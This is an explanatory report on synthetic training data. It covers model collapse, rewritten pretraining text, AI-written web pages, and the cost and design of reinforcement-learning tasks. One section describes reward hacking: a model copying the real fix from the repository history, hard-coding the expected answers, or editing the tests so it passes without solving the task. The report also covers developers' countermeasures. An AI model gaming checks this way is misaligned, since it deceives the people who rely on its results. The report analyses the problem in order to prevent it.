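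*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that, in linear regression, the benefit of filtered data depends on the checker's bias, how strictly it filters and how much synthetic data there is. A biased checker is worse than a noisy one because its mistakes all push the model in the same direction. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset did much better than unchecked synthetic data, and in some settings better than the full human-written set.

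### A worked case of model collapse

Suppose a very simple model learns how adult heights vary. It measures 100 people, calculates their mean and variance, and fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It then draws 100 new heights from that curve, throws the old ones away, and fits a new curve to the new heights. If it keeps repeating this, the expected variance after k rounds is

original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

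where n is the number of heights in each sample. The factor is below 1 because a sample's own mean lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does, so the points look slightly less spread out than they should. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, point out that this is a familiar bias of the standard estimate. In one round with n = 100, it removes only 1% of the variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

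The effect on rare cases is far greater. In the original distribution, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations taller than average. With 37% of the variance left and the mean unchanged, about one person in 2.8 million would be that tall in the model's distribution.

Correcting the bias does not prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero when dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes each estimate right on average. With n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. The average across runs stays at the starting value because the variance grows in a few of them.

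Variance shrinks more slowly with larger samples. With n = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still about 99% of the original. Suresh and colleagues found a similar pattern for words: the time until a model can no longer produce a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being absent from the first synthetic sample, and if it is absent, it can never reappear. A word that occurred 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

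### What happened to language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse mainly to finite samples, but also to models that can't represent the data exactly and training methods that don't find the best fit.

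Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a standard set of Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations alone. They repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test text. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the published curves rise at first and then settle 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.41. This damage is serious, but the models did not descend into gibberish. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

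Generating the text with beam search probably made the result worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out much unusual text before any training begins. Sampling at random from the model's probabilities would have preserved more variety.

A more basic objection is that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write an equally large new collection, and trained a fresh model on the result. The loss rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced old ones. When they added the new stories to the old, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even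 the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If each round adds to the data, the multiple is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the total at that point, so their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, and squaring this gives the terms of the sum. The next table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Its last column is an approximation for the case where developers add real data instead.

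| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Add synthetic data | Add real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the old data prevents a runaway failure, but the model still ends up worse than it began, whereas real data would have made it much better. A model's own unchecked output is therefore no substitute for human text, even when it does little harm. In one experiment with pictures of faces, however, error kept rising slowly even though the team kept all the old data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

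### Why researchers still disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe two teams who looked at the same chart, in which error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because error had risen, and the other said there was no collapse because error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses a definition more relevant to a data shortage, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the fourth column of the table also shows a collapse.

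Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, expect no catastrophic failure in practice. They think models will lose some rare material, but they cannot say how much or how soon. In a simple model of word frequencies, the number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the data set. They calculate that with web-scale data, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. This estimate applies only to total collapse, and rare words disappear much earlier.

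Later theory has mostly supported the view that developers can avoid collapse. Turgeman and Tirer returned to the normal distribution and showed that if all the old data is kept, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original. For n = 100, that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. They also let each new batch contain some real data that the model could not distinguish from the synthetic data. The model then eventually recovers the true distribution if the share of real data stays fixed, however small it is, or shrinks slowly enough.

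But "eventually" can be a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer found that learning the mean is as fast as possible if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and slows increasingly as the synthetic share rises above that. If 90% is synthetic, their equations imply that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much.

Two other studies are more cautious. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that mixing in a small fixed share of it is not enough. This may be compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result, which concerns the long run and assumes that developers keep all the data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even keeping all the data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

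### Measured gains in pretraining

Theories of collapse usually assume that synthetic data is a noisy copy of data the model has already trained on, but developers try to make data that is better than a copy. To test whether this works, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

On larger data sets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text alone. Textbook chapters alone were clearly worse, though a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. When the team tested finer differences in the mixture, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

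Kang and colleagues take the textbook results as partial support for the theory of collapse, and the results for rewritten text as evidence against its strongest form. They cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that as little as 1% synthetic text could cause collapse in a small model. In the new experiments, the loss improved even though a third of the text was synthetic. Both results fit the account of where information comes from, since a rewritten page keeps its author's facts, while an invented textbook chapter has no such source.

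The five- to tenfold gain is probably too generous, because the comparison text was unfiltered. Simply removing messy pages might have achieved part of the gain that came from rewriting them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens and found that pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of questions beat even carefully selected web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on its rewritten text reached the accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, an open web data set, up to 7.7 times faster, and that of one trained on Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic data set, 2.7 times faster. DatologyAI, the company behind *BeyondWeb*, sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

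If these gains come from distillation, where a model learns from a stronger one, they may not extend to the best model in the world, which has no stronger model to learn from. The models Kang and colleagues trained were smaller than the one that rewrote their data, so they could have been picking up its knowledge. But when the team tried rewriting models of three sizes, the one with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 1 billion. Larger rewriting models should have helped if their knowledge were the main source of the gains. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reorganising what the page already contained, which should work for a frontier model too.

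The experiments give less reason for confidence about larger scales. Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text did about as well as one with one-third when they trained on more data, but slightly worse when they trained larger models. They studied only one round of training and measured loss rather than reasoning.

Rewriting takes little compute, unlike ensembles. If a training run used 10²⁶ FLOP and 18 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to read and rewrite 30% of the text, or 0.2% of the run's compute.

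Rewriting text also stretches the supply less than the training gains suggest. If rewritten text makes up 30% of the training data, the same human text fills a data set 1.4 times as large. That postpones data exhaustion by about five months if data sets grow 2.5-fold a year, or eleven months if they grow 1.5-fold. A two-thirds share would triple the data set and postpone exhaustion by one to three years. But some of this gain is already counted, because a rewritten page is a second use of the same page and the estimated stock already includes the gain from repetition.

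### What open developers have disclosed

Synthetic text is now a normal part of training. According to figures collected by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, NVIDIA used language models to rewrite about 2 trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC data set, and Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for the mid-training of its GLM-4.5 models. Z.ai's synthetic tokens were about 2% of the 23 trillion that the models were trained on, but over 100,000 times the size of the mathematics problem set that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning.

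The share of synthetic text is much higher in later stages of training. Hugging Face post-trained its small model SmolLM3 almost entirely on text from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Synthetic text also spreads from one developer to another through public data sets. Motif 3's developers relied heavily on the Nemotron data sets, so they probably trained on some of NVIDIA's rewritten pages.

The leading closed companies publish no comparable figures. Patel and Han consider it obvious that these companies use synthetic data widely, but the share of their pretraining text that is synthetic is unknown.

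### Machine-written text on the web

Developers generate some synthetic data deliberately, but they also collect machine-written pages without meaning to. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a program that detects AI writing to check 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share was over a third.

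The share varies greatly between types of site. The figures are percentages of pages, averaged over six months:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| First half of 2025 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The figures for early 2022 almost certainly reflect false alarms, since AI writing was rare then. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and misses nothing, the true share in July 2026 was about 9%. The figure for recent pages is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection. But that figure agrees with a separate study of the Internet Archive, which found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published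 websites.

No direct evidence so far shows that this text has made newer models worse. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell quickly in 2026, and the small models that Patel and Han trained kept improving with newer public data sets up to 2025. Neither fact rules out harm, because better filtering could have outweighed it. The theory also predicts that damage will appear first in rare facts and less common languages, which loss on code and scores on easy benchmarks would barely measure.

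Conditions on the web are also milder than in the experiments on collapse. People still write most pages, old pages remain available, and someone usually chose to publish the AI text, which acts as a weak filter. But people may choose text because it attracts readers rather than because it is true, so this filter has its own bias.

Cautious developers can rely more on snapshots from before 2022, but these contain nothing about recent events. They can also remove pages that a detector flags. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this would remove little human text, although the detector would miss some machine-written pages. Pew's open detector and a commercial version from the same company disagreed on 4% of pages, a large share given that at most about a tenth of pages are machine-written.

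A fairly cheap experiment could measure the harm from machine-written web pages. Researchers would train identical models on equal amounts of text from a 2021 snapshot of the web, a 2026 snapshot, and the 2026 snapshot without the pages flagged as machine-written, applying the same filters to each. They would then compare the models' losses on human text written before 2022, with separate results for rare subjects and smaller languages. If removing the flagged pages made no difference even for those subjects and languages, developers could stop worrying about machine-written pages at their present share of the web.

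## Whether checkable tasks become the next shortage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gets around a shortage of text because the model generates most of its own training material. DeepSeek needed only about 80,000 questions for R1, plus 8,000 bug fixes. But a company that wants to use far more reinforcement learning needs more tasks. They have to be varied and hard enough for the current model, and each needs a reliable checker. The web contains far fewer such tasks than ordinary pages.

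Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Developers can pretrain every new model on the same encyclopedia article, but a model learns nothing from a task that it already solves on every attempt. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain collected views around the start of 2026 from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. (At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including a success.) Developers might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Training on old tasks again has limited value, as Yue and colleagues' longest run showed.

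### A software task and its environment

An environment consists of the files and programs a model works with and the actions it can take. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the result. Suppose the environment is a copy of a calendar program from just before its developers fixed a leap-year bug. Such an environment usually comes as a container, which packages the code with everything needed to run it. The instruction states that the calendar skips 29 February. The model can search the files, edit them and run the program. When it finishes, the grader checks that the tests that failed before the repair now pass, and that the tests that passed before still do. The model therefore gets no reward if its repair breaks something else.

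Tasks like this are fairly cheap to make because the project's developers have already written a correct fix and often the tests too. Office tasks take more work because vendors build a working copy of the software the model will learn to use, such as a spreadsheet or a travel site. Each copy can support hundreds of tasks, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful.

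Tests also miss much of what makes a repair good. A repair might pass and still make the calendar program hard to maintain. Some graders are therefore language models that score the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics cover more qualities, but a model in training can learn to exploit the scores, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness reward.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

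A model can pass the tests in the calendar example without finding the fault. It can copy the real repair if the container includes the project's later history, or it may find the solution online if it has internet access. It could also add a line that returns the expected answer for the exact dates in the tests, or edit the tests themselves. Researchers call this reward hacking. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in a task, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

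Reward hacking is worse than a wasted attempt because training reinforces it. If one attempt fixes the leap-year fault and another copies the answer, both get the same reward, so the model becomes more likely to do either. Copying usually takes fewer steps than finding the fault, so it is easier to repeat, and it works on other tasks built the same way.

Developers can delete the later history, cut off internet access, restore the original tests before grading and keep some tests hidden. Each measure blocks a known trick, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a task robust. Tricks also make up a larger share of rewarded attempts on harder tasks. If a trick succeeds in 1% of attempts, it accounts for about 5% of the rewarded attempts on tasks that the model solves without the trick 20% of the time, but half of them on tasks that it solves without the trick 1% of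 the time.

### What developers pay for tasks

Most prices in this market are confidential, so the figures that Barber and Denain collected are rough:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| A vendor's contract for three months | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |

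Tasks sold to only one customer cost four to five times as much as tasks that the vendor can sell again.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If it started at $50 million, it would reach $150 million to $250 million. The $1 billion figure was a plan and may include in-house work, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict.

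At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, roughly 6 to 60 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. That sum is about 5% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026, so money is not the main limit yet.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for each task. The company, which sells environments, reasoned from the price of Grok 4's output, $15 per million tokens, that it was inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task. It expected this figure to grow about fivefold within a year. By its estimate, developers spend around $2,400 in compute on each task, which at Grok 4's price would pay for 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. An invented example shows how the argument works. If half of the cheap tasks are faulty but only a tenth of the carefully made ones are, the cost per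 sound task is

(price + compute) / share of tasks that are sound

| | Compute of $500 per task | Compute of $2,400 per task |
|---|---|---|
| $200 task, 50% sound | $1,400 | $5,200 |
| $2,000 task, 90% sound | $2,778 | $4,889 |

Carefully built tasks are the better buy only when training on each one is expensive. Mechanize stands to benefit from this conclusion, and a developer probably pays less for its own computing than the public price of Grok 4. But a faulty task may also teach the model to cheat, while the example counts it only as wasted.

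Vendors find it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and one researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do the job. Longer tasks will make checking more expensive. Before using a task that the model never solves, a careful developer has another expert solve it without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be solved. At $100 an hour, this costs $2,700 for a 27-hour task. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, then after one year the same check on the longest of these tasks would cost $27,000. Using records of real projects would reduce this increase, because somebody has already done the work.

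### Tasks that models write for themselves

Models could remove much of this cost by writing their own tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that writes programming exercises and then solves them. Each exercise has a short program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, so [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. The computer checks each answer by running the program, so nobody has to supply the correct one.

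The model also gets a reward for proposing useful exercises. This reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all succeed or all fail. For example, an exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. As the model improves, it therefore has to propose harder exercises to keep earning the reward.

The method raised average scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Training used only programming exercises, yet the 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Programming models that other teams trained with ordinary RLVR gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Some of the 15.2-point gain probably came from ability that the base model already had but rarely used, since a model built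 for programming starts out weak on mathematics benchmarks.

These models are small. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up, also used small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because its compute was limited. The method works only where a computer can produce the answer. A model could propose a million questions about history or management, but without a checker it would be training on its own unverified answers. For programming and mathematics, model-written tasks could prevent a shortage of exercises, although somebody still has to make sure the exercises resemble useful work.

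### The Riemann hypothesis and exact checking

Mathematics has the best checkers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), by the news site Understanding AI, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

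With such a checker, mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody has read in full, though they still have to confirm that the short formal statement at the end expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The checker also helps a model in training, which can't get a reward for a persuasive argument with a gap in it and can check each intermediate result before building on it.

The proof is also evidence that skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones. Claude can't have learned to prove the hypothesis by attempting it thousands of times for a reward, because every attempt would have failed, leaving nothing to reinforce. It must have combined skills from pretraining and from problems it could already solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a similar result from a month earlier, when OpenAI's AI refuted a central hypothesis of computer science, also with a proof checked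 in Lean.

None of this shows how well a model would do in a field without an exact checker. No program can certify 17 million lines of legal argument or a plan for reforming a hospital. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century, so Claude did not have to decide what was worth proving. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof doesn't show how well Claude would have chosen a direction on its own.

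### Transfer to work without a clear answer

If training on mathematics and code also improves judgement in other fields, a shortage of tasks hardly matters, because developers can produce mathematics and programming exercises almost without limit. If it doesn't, they need new tasks for every field. Beren Millidge already sees some transfer, but a founder who spoke to Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well as others.

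Controlled experiments show clear transfer between subjects that have checkable answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the model trained only on mathematics also improved in science, programming and planning when allowed only a few attempts at each problem. These gains were a third to a half as large as its gain on AIME 2024, a mathematics test. But all these tests have definite answers, so the results don't show that such training improves open-ended work.

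DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 provide a rough test of that. The table shows how many points each of its two later rounds of reinforcement learning added:

| Round of training | AIME 2024 | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tasks only | +15.0 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| Reasoning tasks and general requests | +1.7 | +25.5 | +5.2 |

Training on reasoning improved general answers somewhat, but training directly on general tasks improved them much more. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of direct training, because a model judges the answers in AlpacaEval and may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that supplied the reward. The two rounds of training also started from different versions of the model. Still, the small gain in the first row suggests that training on reasoning did transfer to open-ended work in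 early 2025, but only weakly.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from METR's report of November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. METR had also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

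METR's staff judged none of the test designs good enough to use, but the models had improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This counts against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, in which gains stay within mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence for transfer, since Anthropic may have trained the model directly on similar work, and better pretraining could also have helped. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that METR had only a few such tasks, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving on them.

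OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees' ordinary work than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). METR's time horizon for public models is up to 27 hours, roughly ten times as long.

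Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap in the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolated ones would be roughly nine and six hours. The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the difference. If 15% of office tasks fail at any length because the instructions are vague or a file is missing, the success rate falls to 80% once length causes another 5% to fail.

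A lack of checkers can't explain the whole gap either. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which take some judgement, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models, even though such code is comparatively easy to test. The agents may have struggled because these programming tasks depend on a large, unfamiliar body of code, unlike self-contained benchmark tasks. More realistic environments could help, and vendors are already building them.

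Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, because performance on OpenAI's internal work improved more slowly than the extrapolations. John Schulman sees a similar pattern in everyday use. He told Patel that people are amazed by each new model and then, after about a month, start to notice its weaknesses. If transfer remains this limited, developers will need separate tasks for each kind of work, and some kinds will be very hard to turn into tasks. For example, it may take three months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so 64 attempts at one such task would occupy 64 teams for three months.
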